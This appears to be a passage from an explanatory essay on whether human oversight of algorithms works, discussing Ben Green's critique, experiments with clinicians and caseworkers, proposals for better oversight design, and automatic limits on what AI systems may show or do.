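Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with what research shows people can do. He concluded that people cannot reliably perform the tasks the policies give them.

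If that is right, requiring a person to oversee a faulty system makes the system easier to defend without making it safe. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and it then has less reason to ask whether the system should be making recommendations at all. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output, although the agency chose the system and a vendor built it.

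Green wants to move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification. The agency could not rely on human overseers as a safeguard without evidence that they caught the system's mistakes.

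He writes about governments, and a company has no electorate to approve its internal tools. The closest equivalents are a board, a works council or an independent group like a bank's model reviewers. At the law firm, his proposal would require the partners to show, before the staffing manager received her first list, that scoring associates is a sensible way to allocate work and that she can spot unfair scores. At present they could buy the system, name her as overseer and treat her oversight as proof that the system is fair.

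The experiments support part of this argument. The clinicians who denied being misled, and the recruiters who followed a system after a warning that it discriminated, would both have looked like adequate safeguards on paper. But the child-welfare staff caught many errors, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms doesn't hold for all people in all settings. The knee study complicates the argument in a different way, because the clinicians were poor at resisting bad advice, yet the AI still cut their mistakes by more than two-thirds. A hospital that refused to use it until they became good overseers would have kept the higher number of mistakes. Green could reply that he wants institutions to produce this kind of evidence, and that it would justify using the system because of its results, without anyone having to claim that the clinicians catch all its errors.

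### Better-designed oversight, or automatic limits

One reply to Green is that badly designed oversight causes most of the failures. Gaube and colleagues accept that people often miss errors and sometimes add their own, and that people may be unable to oversee AI in some settings. They argue that an organisation has to create oversight deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them and dividing the work among them. On this view, the doctors in the experiments failed at a task that an organisation should not give to one person working alone.

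The child-welfare study fits this reply well, because the staff had their own source of facts and experience of deciding without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on helping people to identify and correct mistakes. Faas and colleagues give more detailed advice, in 12 recommendations for designing the screens that overseers use. They based these on a marking exercise in which participants felt better about looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly, or making sure that borderline answers got a fair mark, than about checking everything. Participants also wanted to discuss cases with other overseers. The researchers asked people about their experience and did not measure whether the new designs would help them catch more errors, so the recommendations still need testing.

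The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the law to require such tests. Such a law would narrow the disagreement with Green considerably, because an employer that had to publish how many planted errors its overseers caught would find it much harder to use badly designed oversight as an excuse.

Another approach is to limit automatically what a system can show or do, so that less depends on people noticing errors. The researchers in the knee study proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis when its output fell in a range where it misled clinicians more often than it helped them, which would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that this would cut the number of times the system misled somebody from 132 to 77, while the number of times it corrected a mistake would fall only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would fall by just 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated these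 figures from the answers they already had, without running the experiment again, and two of them worked for a company that develops medical AI.

Withholding low-confidence answers works only if the system has low confidence in its wrong answers. An expenses assistant that finds the old travel policy in its folder would give the £180 limit with high confidence, because the document states it plainly, so that wrong answer would get through every time.

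Limits on an AI system's actions work even when the person overseeing it is not paying attention. The invented firm allowed its assistant to approve only claims below £200, so no single wrong approval could cost more than that, even if the claims clerk missed it. But a person still had to choose that limit, and someone has to be able to lower it when the assistant starts approving claims for the wrong hotels.
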